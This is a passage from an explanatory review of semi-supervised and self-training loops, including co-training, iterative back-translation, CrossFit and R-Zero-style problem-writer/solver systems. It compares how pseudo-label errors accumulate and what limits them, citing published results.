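CrossFit cut false agreement by half or more, apparently because fewer labels were wrong and the solver matched a smaller share of the wrong ones. With the 9B model, wrong labels fell from 26.3% to 14.9%, and the share of them that the solver's responses matched fell from about a third to a quarter.

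Lost credit also rose. With the 4B model, it rose by 1.8 points while false agreement fell by 3.1. A solver that hasn't learned a wrong label is more likely to give the right answer and earn no credit for it. Lost credit reduces the reward's accuracy, but it is less dangerous than false agreement because it doesn't reward the solver for copying a mistake.

Multi-sample verification reduced false agreement much less, and with the 4B model it left label accuracy unchanged. Its higher solver accuracy is hard to interpret because the filter may reject difficult questions. Chen and colleagues warn that rejecting difficult questions can also reduce false agreement without improving learning.

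A check can be more independent if it uses other models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) trained a 7B model on its own solutions that matched the consensus of three models from other families. The model's score on a standard mathematics test rose by 8.5 points, about 81% of the gain from using the true answers. On every benchmark, this method worked at least as well as training on solutions that matched the model's own majority answer. *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier. The copy can't learn errors that arise during the loop, but it keeps those it started with.

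### Which part of the split matters

CrossFit changes both the evaluator and, over time, the questions. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues took 3,000 saved questions with their pseudo-labels and changed only the training data of the solver that evaluated them. The table shows the resulting false agreement.

| Solver used for evaluation | 4B | 9B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main solver, as in the coupled loop | 5.8% | 7.3% |
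| Separate solver, trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Separate solver, trained on all the data | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Separate solver, questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Separate solver, questions split by document | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Same split by document, half the extra training | 0.5% | 0.2% |

A separate evaluator trained on the same data barely helps, because it learns the same wrong labels. A random split of the questions helps a little. If a document produces four questions, the evaluator for one of them will have trained on at least one of the other three in seven cases out of eight, and it can learn the mistake about the bridge from any one it has seen. Splitting by document avoids this. *Lightning OPD 2.0* (2026) uses cross-fitting when training a language model on its own outputs with feedback from a teacher model, and it similarly keeps all outputs from the same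 prompt in one fold.

Splitting by document nearly eliminated false agreement, even though the questions and pseudo-labels were the same. Solver accuracy on these questions also rose, from 68.7% to 77.0% with the 4B model and from 71.7% to 86.8% with the 9B model. The evaluator had trained on fewer questions, but it hadn't learned wrong answers from the documents it was tested on. With half the extra training, false agreement was almost the same, so extra computation doesn't explain the result.

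Multi-sample verification was again weaker. On saved questions, it left false agreement at 4.3% and 5.6% when the main solver did the evaluation. Adding the split by document reduced these rates to 0.5% and 0.0%.

With the split, the remaining false agreement is close to the 0.4% and 0.3% in the first round of the coupled loop. This suggests that the models shared few errors on these questions before the loop and that most false agreement came from training on the same documents. In the full CrossFit runs, however, false agreement still rose to 3.0% and 3.7% by the third round.

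Even with the data split, a running loop can still amplify errors in several ways. The question-writer earns rewards on both folds and writes questions for both, so it can carry a mistake from one to the other. Two documents in different folds may contain the same misleading passage. The reward can also favour wrong labels that the evaluator sometimes happens to match, even if the evaluator never trained on the document. This last problem can't occur in this test, because the saved questions can't change in response to the reward.

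### Results on outside questions

Chen and colleagues tested the main solvers on 1,325 questions from seven public benchmarks with known answers. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. The table gives average accuracy, with each benchmark weighted equally. Search-R1 is a search system trained on existing questions with known answers.

| Method | 4B | 9B |
|---|---:|---:|
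| Starting model | 38.4% | 40.9% |
| Search-R1 | 40.1% | 43.4% |
| Coupled loop | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| Multi-sample verification | 40.7% | 43.6% |
| CrossFit | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Both | 49.1% | 51.5% |

CrossFit beat the coupled loop by 8.8 and 8.4 points and improved on every benchmark at both sizes. The gains averaged 10.0 and 10.9 points on questions that require several linked facts, compared with 7.3 and 5.2 points on simpler ones. Its lead over the coupled loop had been only 4.2 and 4.3 points after the second round, so it was still growing when training ended.

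With 1,325 questions, the sampling error of an overall score is about 1.4 points. CrossFit's advantage is much larger than that, but the gains from multi-sample verification (0.7 and 0.8 points) and from adding verification to CrossFit (0.3 points) are smaller.

CrossFit increased the reserved computing time by 72% for the 4B model and 79% for the 9B model, while verification increased it by about 90%. With half the extra training, CrossFit would add 36% to 40%. This reduced version nearly matched the full one on the saved questions, but Chen and colleagues didn't report its benchmark scores.

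All these experiments used one model family and stopped after three rounds. In Yue and colleagues' original *Dr. Zero* experiments, a 7B model's average score fell from 37.2% to 36.0% in the third round, so problems can appear late. Chen and colleagues repeated the tests on saved questions with five random seeds but report no repeats of the full loop.

The measurements of false agreement also depend on a language model's judgement, with no reported check by people. GPT-6 Astra had the source document, which makes its task easier, but it could still share some of the solver's mistakes. The unresolved 14% may be harder than the rest. The benchmark results don't have this weakness because they use existing reference answers.

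CrossFit also doesn't have the statistical guarantees of cross-fitting, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it does. Those guarantees require independent examples and an orthogonal formula. In CrossFit, each round's questions depend on earlier rewards, and both additional solvers start from the same pretrained model.

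## What do trials in classification and translation show?

Training two models on each other's predictions tends to improve classification and translation when the first labels are fairly accurate and neither model is much weaker than the other. The trials differ mainly in how the two models differ from each other, how many trusted labels they use and how they filter pseudo-labels. The same method can improve results on one dataset and worsen them on another.

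### Early trials on language tasks

Pierce and Cardie (2001), in *Limitations of Co-Training for Natural Language Learning from Large Datasets*, used co-training to mark simple noun phrases, such as "the old bridge", in text, a task that usually needs many labelled examples. Co-training closed 36% of the gap in error between the initial classifiers and classifiers trained on true labels for all the data. For example, if full supervision had cut the error from 10% to 5%, co-training would have cut it to 8.2%. Wrong pseudo-labels then built up and stopped further progress. Results improved when a person corrected the wrong pseudo-labels, which brought new information into the training loop.

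In *Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views*, Ng and Cardie (2003) studied coreference resolution, the task of deciding which phrases in a text refer to the same person or thing. One annotated text supplied about 3,500 labelled pairs of phrases, and 29 other texts supplied almost half a million unlabelled pairs. The task's 25 features don't divide naturally into two views, and Ng and Cardie tried three ways of splitting them, including a random split.

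They compared co-training with two methods that use all the features together. Their version of self-training trains a committee of classifiers on bootstrap samples and accepts a pseudo-label only if every member predicts it. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gives every unlabelled pair a probability for each class, refits the model to those probabilities, and repeats. The table shows F-scores on two standard test sets. An F-score combines precision (the share of proposed links that are right) and recall (the share of true links found).

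| Method | MUC-6 | MUC-7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labelled text only | 55.5 | 43.8 |
| Co-training | 60.1 | 53.3 |
| Self-training with a committee | 64.1 | 58.3 |
| EM | 57.6 | 46.4 |
| EM with feature selection | 65.4 | 60.5 |

On MUC-6, co-training raised precision from 52.9% to 81.9% but lowered recall from 58.3% to 47.5%. Ng and Cardie take the low recall as a sign that neither view was sufficient. The F-score peaked after 220 rounds, and after 570 it was below its starting value.

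Ng and Cardie picked the best settings by looking at the test scores, which inflates the results of every method. It should inflate co-training's results most, because they tried 45 combinations of settings for it and checked each one every ten rounds, compared with 13 committee sizes for self-training. Co-training still scored lower than self-training. However, much of self-training's lead on MUC-6 came from voting, since the committee scored 58.5 before it used any unlabelled data. The unlabelled data then added 5.6 points to the committee's score, compared with 4.6 points for the co-trained pair.

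Plain EM did poorly, probably because its model treats the features as independent within each class, while many of them overlap. The improved version adds features one at a time and favours sets that give a realistic share of positive pairs, a figure that has to come from outside the loop.

### Accurate first labels, and enough of them

Lang and colleagues obtained both large gains and a clear loss from the same design. They paired a smaller model, DeBERTa, with either GPT-3, which had four labelled examples in its prompts, or T0, a public model with 3 billion parameters, which had no labelled examples. They trained only a layer on top of GPT-3's outputs, and only the prompt for T0.

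The task in RTE and CB is to judge whether one passage implies another, in TREC to sort questions by the type of answer they need, and in BoolQ to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table gives percentage accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy of the trainable part of the large model when trained with true labels for the whole training set.

| Large model and task | Large model before | Large model after | Small model after | Large model, all true labels |
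|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3, RTE | 62.8 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 67.8 |
| GPT-3, CB | 76.8 | 83.5 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| GPT-3, TREC | 77.2 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 91.9 |
| T0, RTE | 68.9 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 90.6 |
| T0, CB | 58.9 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 80.4 |
| T0, BoolQ | 56.4 | 49.1 | 48.9 | 86.9 |

The loop that gained 18 points on RTE started by using the cut statistic to select half of T0's pseudo-labels. This method favours examples whose nearest neighbours have the same pseudo-label. The selected half was 90% accurate, although T0 was right on only 69% of the test examples.

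On BoolQ, the labels that DeBERTa selected after the first training step were right about half the time. Blum and Mitchell's guarantee requires the labels' error rates on positives and on negatives to add up to less than 1. The sum was 0.93 for DeBERTa's labels and 0.98 for the T0 labels that followed, so the labels contained almost no usable information. The initial accuracy was 56.4%, but about 62% of the questions in DeBERTa's selection had the same answer, so always giving that answer would have been right more often.

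Training on CB fell short of its potential for a different reason. DeBERTa's selected labels were 98% accurate after the first step, but CB has only 250 training examples, and the selection left 112 for training T0's prompt. The prompt, which has 40,960 adjustable numbers, overfitted. T0's next labels were worse, DeBERTa learned from them, and the two models ended up almost identical.

The loop can also correct labels when the models complement each other. In one round, only 39% of the labels selected from the GPT-3 side for one category of TREC question were correct. After DeBERTa trained on those labels, 58% of the labels it selected for that category were correct.

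These experiments used trusted labels beyond those in the prompts. Lang and colleagues chose the number of rounds and the selection rates using 500 labelled TREC examples, then kept those settings for every task. The models were not trained on these labels, but the TREC result in particular depends on them.

### Partners of unequal strength

A weak view limits what a strong model can learn from it. In the RTE experiment with GPT-3, DeBERTa reached only 67.4% accuracy, although it can reach 93.3% when trained on true labels. Its GPT-3-based partner reached only 67.8% even with full supervision. Replacing GPT-3 with T0, whose prompt could be trained directly, removed most of that limit.

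In *Meta Co-Training*, Rothenberger and Diochnos (2023) systematically varied the strength of the partners. They built views from five pretrained vision models, which they left unchanged, and trained a small classifier on each model's output. The main test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with true labels for about 128,000 training images (10%). The table shows four pairings with DINOv2, the strongest of the five. The paired results come from multiplying the two classifiers' predictions.

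| Partner of DINOv2 | DINOv2 alone | Partner alone | Co-training | Meta co-training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 82.7% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| EsViT | 82.7% | 75.8% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| MAE | 82.7% | 48.5% | 81.8% | 81.2% |
| SwAV | 82.7% | 32.6% | 78.5% | 77.3% |

DINOv2 paired with either of the two weak partners did worse than DINOv2 alone. Some of that drop in performance may come from combining the predictions, because a weak classifier can make the combined prediction worse even if it never passes labels to its partner.

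Exchanging labels seems to have contributed little even to the gain with CLIP. On ImageNet, the accuracy of ordinary co-training fell over the rounds, so the pair was most accurate at the start, when both classifiers had been trained only on true labels. Accuracy did rise on Food101, a set of food photographs. Rothenberger and Diochnos attribute the decline on ImageNet to views of unequal strength, since it was smaller for closely matched pairs.

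The researchers rule out dependence between the views on the basis of a weak test. They trained networks to convert one view into another, then trained a classifier on the converted features. Its accuracy was at most 0.156%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. But if both views reveal the class, a network can identify the class from one view and predict that class's average features in the other. A working converter would therefore have scored far above chance even if the views were conditionally independent. The near-chance score more likely means that the conversion networks failed.

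Meta co-training uses the true labels to judge the pseudo-labels, much as Pham and colleagues did with a single teacher and student. Each model labels batches for the other, which takes a training step on those labels. The model that gave the labels becomes more likely to give such labels again if the step improves its partner's predictions on examples with true labels, and less likely if the step makes them worse.

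This helps most where ordinary co-training does badly. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 76.0% with 10% of the true labels and from 29.5% to 58.1% with 1%. On Food101 with 10%, where ordinary co-training already reached 94.7%, it added only 0.1 percentage points. But it doesn't make up for poor views. On photographs of aircraft it reached 40.1%, compared with 57.1% for REACT, an earlier method that adapts the vision model itself.

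### Labels from a larger model

In some systems, a large model supplies all the pseudo-labels, which stay fixed during training. Two smaller networks only set how much weight each label gets, so they can't introduce new wrong labels or correct existing ones.

Rahman and Caragea (2025), in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, used labels from Phi-3, a language model with 14 billion parameters. Two much smaller networks trained on every label, and each weighted the examples for the other. The weights depended on the average *c* and standard deviation *v* of the probability that a network gave Phi-3's label over the course of training. One network supplied the weight *c* + *v* and the other supplied *c* − *v*.

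Both formulas give a high weight to a label that a network has consistently assigned a high probability, and a low weight to one that it has consistently assigned a low probability. They differ on labels whose probability has fluctuated. With *c* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.4, one formula gives a weight of 0.9 and the other gives 0.1. The two networks therefore learn from different examples and stay less alike.

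Rahman and Caragea removed parts of the method in turn. The table gives average error rates on three datasets (product reviews, business reviews and questions), each with two numbers of trusted labels.

| Version | Error |
|---|---:|
| Full method | 32.96% |
| Both networks start from the same trusted labels | 33.48% |
| One network, using either weight at random | 33.89% |
| Two networks, no weights | 37.21% |
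| Ordinary co-training, no Phi-3 labels | 40.78% |
| Full method with true labels in place of Phi-3's | 29.80% |

Weighting accounts for most of the improvement. One weighted network beat two unweighted ones by 3.3 points, and adding a second weighted network reduced the error by another 0.9 points. Some of that 0.9 may come from averaging the two networks' predictions. The comparison with ordinary co-training mainly shows the value of Phi-3's labels, because the ordinary version didn't have them.

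On these datasets, Phi-3 used its most common label about twice as often as its least common one, although the true classes were equally common. The full method still had a lower average error than Phi-3 across five datasets (23.3% compared with 25.0%). The exception was IMDB, a set of film reviews, where Phi-3 had an error of 4.8% and the trained networks had an error of about 6.7%.

Quadrupling the number of trusted labels made little difference, reducing the error by 0.1 points on product reviews, 0.2 on business reviews and 1.2 on questions.

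They mattered far more in *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching*, which trained networks to find cars, pedestrians and other objects in traffic scenes. The vision-language model OWLv2 drew labelled boxes around the objects. Two detectors with different random starting weights then trained on these boxes by co-teaching.

The new method selects individual boxes, so it can discard a bad box and keep the good ones in the same photograph. The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes.

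| Dataset | One detector, no selection | Co-teaching by image | Co-teaching by box | One detector, true labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KITTI | 31.1 | 39.4 | 46.6 | 90.3 |
| ACDC | 20.1 | 23.1 | 27.3 | 29.6 |
| BDD100K | 32.1 | 36.9 | 43.2 | 51.9 |

Selecting by box closed 26% of the gap to true labels on KITTI, 56% on BDD100K and 76% on ACDC, which contains scenes in fog, rain and snow. The ACDC figure is high partly because even true labels gave a score below 30.

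These results don't show how much the second detector contributes, because no test had a single detector select its own boxes. In Han and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiments, most of the benefit came from selection alone. The co-taught detectors also trained for 300 passes, while the detector without selection trained for 200.

On KITTI, replacing 10% of the pseudo-labels with true labels raised the score from 46.6 to 58.0, and replacing 25% raised it to 77.8. The effect is probably this large because true labels can restore objects that OWLv2 never marked, which filtering can't do.

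The rule for selecting boxes also mattered. Selecting by the sum of the position and class errors gave 46.6, while selecting by class error alone gave 4.5, far worse than no selection.

### A language model and a graph network

In *Beyond the Golden Teacher* (Peng, Gu and colleagues, 2026), both models supply labels and keep learning. They classify linked items that contain text, such as research papers that cite each other. A language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, reads the text of each paper and of the papers linked to it, while a small graph network mainly uses the links.

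The training sets had three labelled examples per class, or between 9 and 120 true labels in total, and these stayed in training in every round. At least 500 more labels were set aside for validation, so the trials used more trusted data than the training sets contained.

On Cora, a set of 2,708 papers in seven fields, the graph network alone was 70.7% accurate and Llama without any training was 66.2% accurate. Training the two together raised Llama's accuracy to 85.8%. The best earlier method, in which a graph network filters labels for a language model only once, reached 77.9%. The labels the graph network passed on were 97% to 100% accurate in every round. The accuracy of Llama's labels rose from 80% to about 87%, while its accuracy on test papers rose from 78.9% in round 1 to 85.9% in round 19.

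The two models fail on different papers. On a larger citation network, before the models were trained on each other's labels, the graph network misclassified about 85% of the papers with a single link and 65% of those with many. Llama was wrong about half the time regardless of the number of links. The graph network was therefore less accurate however many links a paper had, but its labels were still useful to Llama because it passed on only the most confident ones.

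To test whether both models need to keep learning, Peng and colleagues trained the graph network once and then left it unchanged. Llama's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 76.7% on PubMed, a set of medical papers, and from 82.8% to 79.8% on a set of Amazon products. Keeping only the labels on which both models agreed also did worse than selecting labels by confidence, by 5.0 points on Citeseer, another citation network, since a model learns little from a label it already predicts.

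Every two rounds, the method also takes a riskier step. It finds items on which Llama first disagreed with the graph network and then changed its answer to match, and it trains Llama to prefer the new answer. The method doesn't check that answer against a true label, so this step would also reinforce a mistake that Llama had learned from the graph network. Even so, leaving the step out lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on PubMed and 3.1 on the Amazon products.

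The scores in these ablation tests are the best test accuracy from any round, and the full method's scores match those in the main results. The main results are therefore probably somewhat too high. On WikiCS, a set of Wikipedia articles, the full method scored 74.8%, against 74.5% for Llama prompted to reason step by step, with no training. With 1,000 test items, that difference is well within sampling error.

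### Iterative back-translation

In translation, the two models work in opposite directions. Iterative back-translation, which works like the Chinese–English loop of Zhang and colleagues, normally starts with models trained on real sentence pairs. For example, in each round an English-to-French model translates real English sentences, a French-to-English model trains to recover the originals from the translations, and then the two swap roles.

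Hoang, Koehn and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Back-Translation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that the method improved translation whether there were many real sentence pairs or few. It gave the best BLEU scores reported until then on a standard German–English test from 2017, in both directions. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one.

*Explaining and Generalizing Back-Translation through Wake-Sleep* (2018) relates the method to an algorithm from the 1990s. Let *y* be a real English sentence and *x* its unknown French source. The forward model p(y|x) translates French into English. The backward model q(x|y) guesses the French source, and so approximates

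p(x|y) = p(x)·p(y|x) / p(y)

Computing the exact probability p(y) of an English sentence y would mean summing over every possible French sentence. In the wake phase of wake-sleep training, the backward model guesses a French source for each real English sentence, and the forward model trains to recover the English. In the sleep phase, the forward model translates French sentences, and the backward model trains to recover the French. Ordinary back-translation trains the backward model only once, whereas wake-sleep would retrain both models in turn.

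The wake phase raises a lower bound on how probable the real English is under the model:

log p(y) ≥ E_q[log p(x) + log p(y|x) − log q(x|y)]

The bound is tight when q(x|y) equals p(x|y). The sleep phase reduces a different measure of the difference between them from the one in the bound, so it can lower the bound. A full round therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, whereas a round of exact EM never makes the observed data less probable.

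An invented example shows how a weak first system can harm later training. Suppose "dog" and "chien" are nine times as common as "cat" and "chat", and the English-to-French model confuses the two animals 10% of the time. The models train only on machine-made pairs, reproduce the proportions in them and ignore the rest of the sentence. Because "dog" is more common, its mistranslations produce "chat" as often as correct translations of "cat" do. The French-to-English model then learns that "chat" means "dog" half the time. The table shows the English-to-French model's errors after each full round.

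| Rounds | Error on "dog" | Error on "cat" | Overall error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 18.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 25.3% | 5.7% |
| Limit | 3.1% | 27.9% | 5.6% |

Average accuracy improves in every round, but accuracy on the rarer word steadily falls. If the first system confuses the animals only 2% of the time, the error on "cat" settles at 5.9%. Mixing in an equal number of real sentence pairs helps more. When the first system again confuses the animals 10% of the time, the errors fall to 1.8% on "dog" and 3.0% on "cat" after one round, then continue towards zero.

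If the models always chose the most probable translation, the errors in this example would disappear at once, because the correct translation of each word starts with a probability of 90%. But if the first system gave "chien" a 60% probability as the translation of "cat", it would choose "chien" every time, and "chat" would never appear in the machine-made French.

Context helps real systems tell words apart, since a sentence about barking is rarely about a cat. In experiments on unsupervised translation, which starts without real sentence pairs, the initial system had a relatively small effect on the final result. However, BLEU scores are calculated over a whole test set and can fail to reflect errors in rare words.

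### Conditions that recur in gains and losses

The next table compares some of the classification trials. The trusted labels are those used in training, and the results are changes in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

| Task | Difference between the models | Trusted labels | Filtering | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Coreference, MUC-6 | Split features | About 3,500 | Most confident | F-score up 4.6 at its peak, later below the start |
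| RTE with T0 | Different pretrained models | 0 | Agreement with neighbours | T0 up 18.1 |
| BoolQ with T0 | Different pretrained models | 0 | Agreement with neighbours | T0 down 7.3 |
| ImageNet, ordinary co-training | Different pretrained views | About 128,000 | Most confident 10% | Accuracy fell over the rounds |
| Traffic objects, KITTI | Random starting weights | 0 | Lowest-loss boxes | Score up 15.5 points |
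| Cora | Text and links | 21 | Most confident, rising share | Llama up 7.0 from round 1 to 19 |

The number of trusted labels doesn't predict which loops succeed. Performance on RTE improved greatly without any, while performance on ImageNet declined with 128,000. The accuracy of the first selected labels is a better predictor, as the contrast between RTE and BoolQ shows, but CB's small dataset limited the gains there, even with nearly perfect labels.

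Trusted labels help most when they supply something the pseudo-labels lack. On KITTI they marked objects the pseudo-labels missed, and in meta co-training they showed which pseudo-labels had done harm. Filtering keeps a weak partner's best labels, but it depends on a score that separates good labels from bad ones, which the class error alone didn't do on KITTI.

Performance repeatedly drops in trials where the first labels are close to chance, one view is much weaker than the other, or the loop runs for many rounds with nothing to correct its labels. Co-training also tends to do worse than methods that keep the features together when splitting them leaves neither model with enough information.

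Published trials probably make two-model loops look more reliable than they are. Researchers have more reason to publish a new method when it wins, and a failed loop may never become a paper. The loops that do best are mostly ones introduced in the same papers that test them. Ordinary co-training does badly in the comparisons by Rothenberger and Diochnos and by Rahman and Caragea, but there it is the baseline for a newer method, and developers may tune a baseline less carefully than their own method.

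## What do trials with language models that write or label their own problems show?

Language models that write their own problems usually score higher on outside tests for the first few rounds, even as their labels become less accurate. In several longer runs without outside guidance, the test scores later fell too. Label accuracy drops partly because training rewards one model for writing problems that are hard for the other.

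### How the loop picks its problems and labels

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, introduced a design that many later systems build on. Two copies of one base model become a problem-writer and a solver, and both improve by reinforcement learning. Each round has four steps:

1. The problem-writer produces mathematics problems, and the solver answers each one ten times.
2. The problem-writer trains on a reward that is highest when half of the ten answers agree. The solver stays fixed.
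3. The updated problem-writer produces 8,000 new problems. The solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The loop keeps a problem only if between three and seven answers match the label.
4. The solver trains on these problems, earning 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

If *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one, the problem-writer's reward is

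1 − 2·|p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for problems worded like others in the same batch.

The solver produces all the labels, so it trains on its own majority answers, like the self-rewarding models in the Co-RL experiments. The problem-writer affects only which problems the solver trains on, but this matters greatly because the problem-writer is rewarded more for problems on which the solver's vote is close.

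Suppose the solver only ever gives one of two answers to a problem, one right and one wrong. The table shows how often a majority vote over ten attempts is right, counting a tie as half, and the problem-writer's average reward before any penalty.

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the vote is right | Average reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.58 |
| 60% | 73% | 0.71 |
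| 50% | 50% | 0.75 |

The reward is highest where the label is no better than a coin toss. Labels on real problems are often more reliable than that, because a right answer with half of the votes wins easily if the wrong answers are all different. But the reward is the same whether the wrong answers agree or differ. A problem on which seven of ten answers repeat the same mistake also passes the filter, and the solver is then rewarded for making that mistake.

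The filter removes many ambiguous or badly posed problems, on which few answers agree. When Huang and colleagues turned it off, the average score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning.

### Label accuracy and test scores by round

The next table shows the accuracy of majority-vote labels in two systems. For R-Zero, with a 4-billion-parameter (4B) model, Huang and colleagues used reference answers from GPT-4o in one test and Gemini in another. The last column comes from *AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which trained a single 7B model to write problems, solve them and check the solutions. Its reference answers came from DeepSeek-R1.

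| Round | R-Zero, GPT-4o reference | R-Zero, Gemini reference | AERO, majority vote |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 44.5% |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 43.3% |
| 5 | – | – | 35.1% |

Measured label accuracy depends heavily on who supplies the reference answers. The two figures for R-Zero's third round differ by 14 points. A reference model that makes more mistakes on harder problems would also make the decline look larger than it is. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a system called DiagEvo, uses reference answers that people checked and corrected. Label accuracy in its unguided version, called free exploration, still fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth.

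Test scores followed a different course. The table gives R-Zero's average on seven mathematics benchmarks for three model sizes.

| Round | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The smallest model peaked in that round and the largest in the third, but in every round the labels were about equally accurate at all three sizes when measured against Gemini's reference. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the only cause of the decline, and probably not the main one. They suspect a form of model collapse, in which the problems become less varied and the model's biases grow.

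The share of wrong labels also says nothing about how many of the errors are systematic, and none of these trials measured that.

In DiagEvo's tests with an 8B model, the mathematics score under free exploration peaked at 69.5% in the third round and fell to 68.0% by the seventh. This was a different run from the one whose label accuracy fell from 83% to 65%, and it used a stricter filter. AERO's scores mostly kept rising, and its 8B model's average on nine benchmarks rose in every round, from 49.1% to 54.2% after five. However, AERO doesn't use plain majority labels, and its own labels were more accurate.

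Using two separate models helped. When Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero with one 4B model in both roles, its label accuracy, measured against Gemini's answers, fell from 63.4% in the first round to 32.6% in the third, compared with 48.8% for two separate models. The single model's test score peaked after one round. They suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

### Harder problems or a worse solver?

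Falling label accuracy could mean that the problems are getting harder or that the solver is getting worse. To distinguish these explanations, Huang and colleagues took 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and gave all 600 to the solver from every round. The table shows how often each version of the solver matched GPT-4o's answers.

| Problems from | Starting model | Solver, round 1 | Solver, round 2 | Solver, round 3 |
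|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Round 1 | 48.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Round 2 | 52.5% | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% |
| Round 3 | 44.0% | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% |

The first-round solver scores 59% on the first set and 47% on the third, so the problems got harder for it. The third-round solver does at least as well as the earlier ones on every set, although with 200 problems most of these differences are within sampling error. Harder problems therefore explain the falling label accuracy over these three rounds better than a worse solver does. The test does not cover the fourth round, when the model's benchmark score dropped.

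In each round, Wei and colleagues gave the same 200 problems to solvers that had been trained in different ways. On the fifth-round problems, majority labels were 65% accurate after free exploration, 72% after training guided by a memory of past errors, and 75% when training also used a stricter filter. Because the problems were identical, the 10-point gap comes from the solvers, so part of the low label accuracy under free exploration is due to what the solver has learned, or failed to learn. Wei and colleagues don't specify which version's problem-writer supplied the shared problems, so the comparison may favour one solver.

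Problems can also become harder just by getting longer. A solver can fail on a long problem because of its length or a confusing story, and the problem-writer is then rewarded even though the solver learns little mathematics. Without the memory, the average problem grew from 46 to 169 words. With it, the average stayed near 73 words after the second round, and the problems still became more difficult.

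### A small amount of human data

One remedy is to give both models some problems written by people. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system called R-Few. The system uses either 1% or 5% of the examples (about 2,300 or 11,600) in WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers from the web.

R-Few gives the problem-writer zero to five randomly chosen examples from these anchor data before it writes each problem. It trains the solver on a mixture of these human examples and generated problems, keeping only those of middling difficulty for the solver and giving the human examples extra weight. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the whole of WebInstruct.

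| Method | 4B | 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the data, the 8B model slightly outperformed the one trained on all of it, while the 4B model stayed well behind. The gain from 1% is small enough to treat with caution, because R-Few's 1.4-point lead over R-Zero is about as large as the difference between two reported results for SPICE, a method that writes its questions from documents. Yu and colleagues give SPICE an 8B average of 55.4, while Wei and colleagues list 53.9 in their comparison.

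The human examples clearly changed the problems. Under R-Zero, a measure of variety in wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then rose as the problems became very long. Under R-Few, both variety and length stayed fairly steady. But Yu and colleagues didn't track label accuracy, so their results can't show whether the human data also made the labels more reliable.

The order of training may matter too. Huang and colleagues trained R-Zero's models on human-labelled mathematics problems after the loop ran. Compared with training on the human labels alone, this raised the best score by 2.4 points for the 4B model and 3.7 points for the 8B model. Mixing the human problems into the loop worked less well than adding them afterwards. R-Few does mix human problems into the loop, but it also shows them to the problem-writer.

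### A memory of past errors

DiagEvo guides the problem-writer with a record of the solver's failures. After each round, a separate language model that doesn't change during training compares two attempts at a problem, one that matches the majority label and one that doesn't. It finds the first step where they differ and writes a general description of the cause.

In one case, the solver had to solve log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Both attempts reached 3 ± 2√3, but only one checked that *x* must be greater than 5. The memory recorded a failure to check the original conditions. In later rounds, the problem-writer produced problems that required such checks. One asked for the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x. An earlier response accepted both 3 and −2 and answered 1, while a later one rejected −2 and answered 3.

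DiagEvo generates more new problems for causes of failure that come up often. Once the solver's answers to problems about a cause agree 70% of the time on average, DiagEvo stops targeting that cause unless new failures appear. It still uses part of each round for free exploration, which can reveal other weaknesses.

DiagEvo's second filter requires the most common answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. A problem with votes of 5 and 4 fails, while one with 6 and 3 passes. Adding this rule to the usual limits on agreement raised the mathematics score by 1.4 points.

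The full system scored 72.3% in mathematics with an 8B model, compared with 67.8% for R-Zero and 69.5% for free exploration. The memory delayed the decline, moving the peak from the third round to the fifth, but the score still fell to 71.4% by the seventh.

These results needed some outside help. Wei and colleagues used 600 labelled questions to tune the settings and choose when to stop. The model that diagnosed errors had also been trained separately beforehand, though using a much larger model for diagnosis raised the mathematics average by only 1 point.

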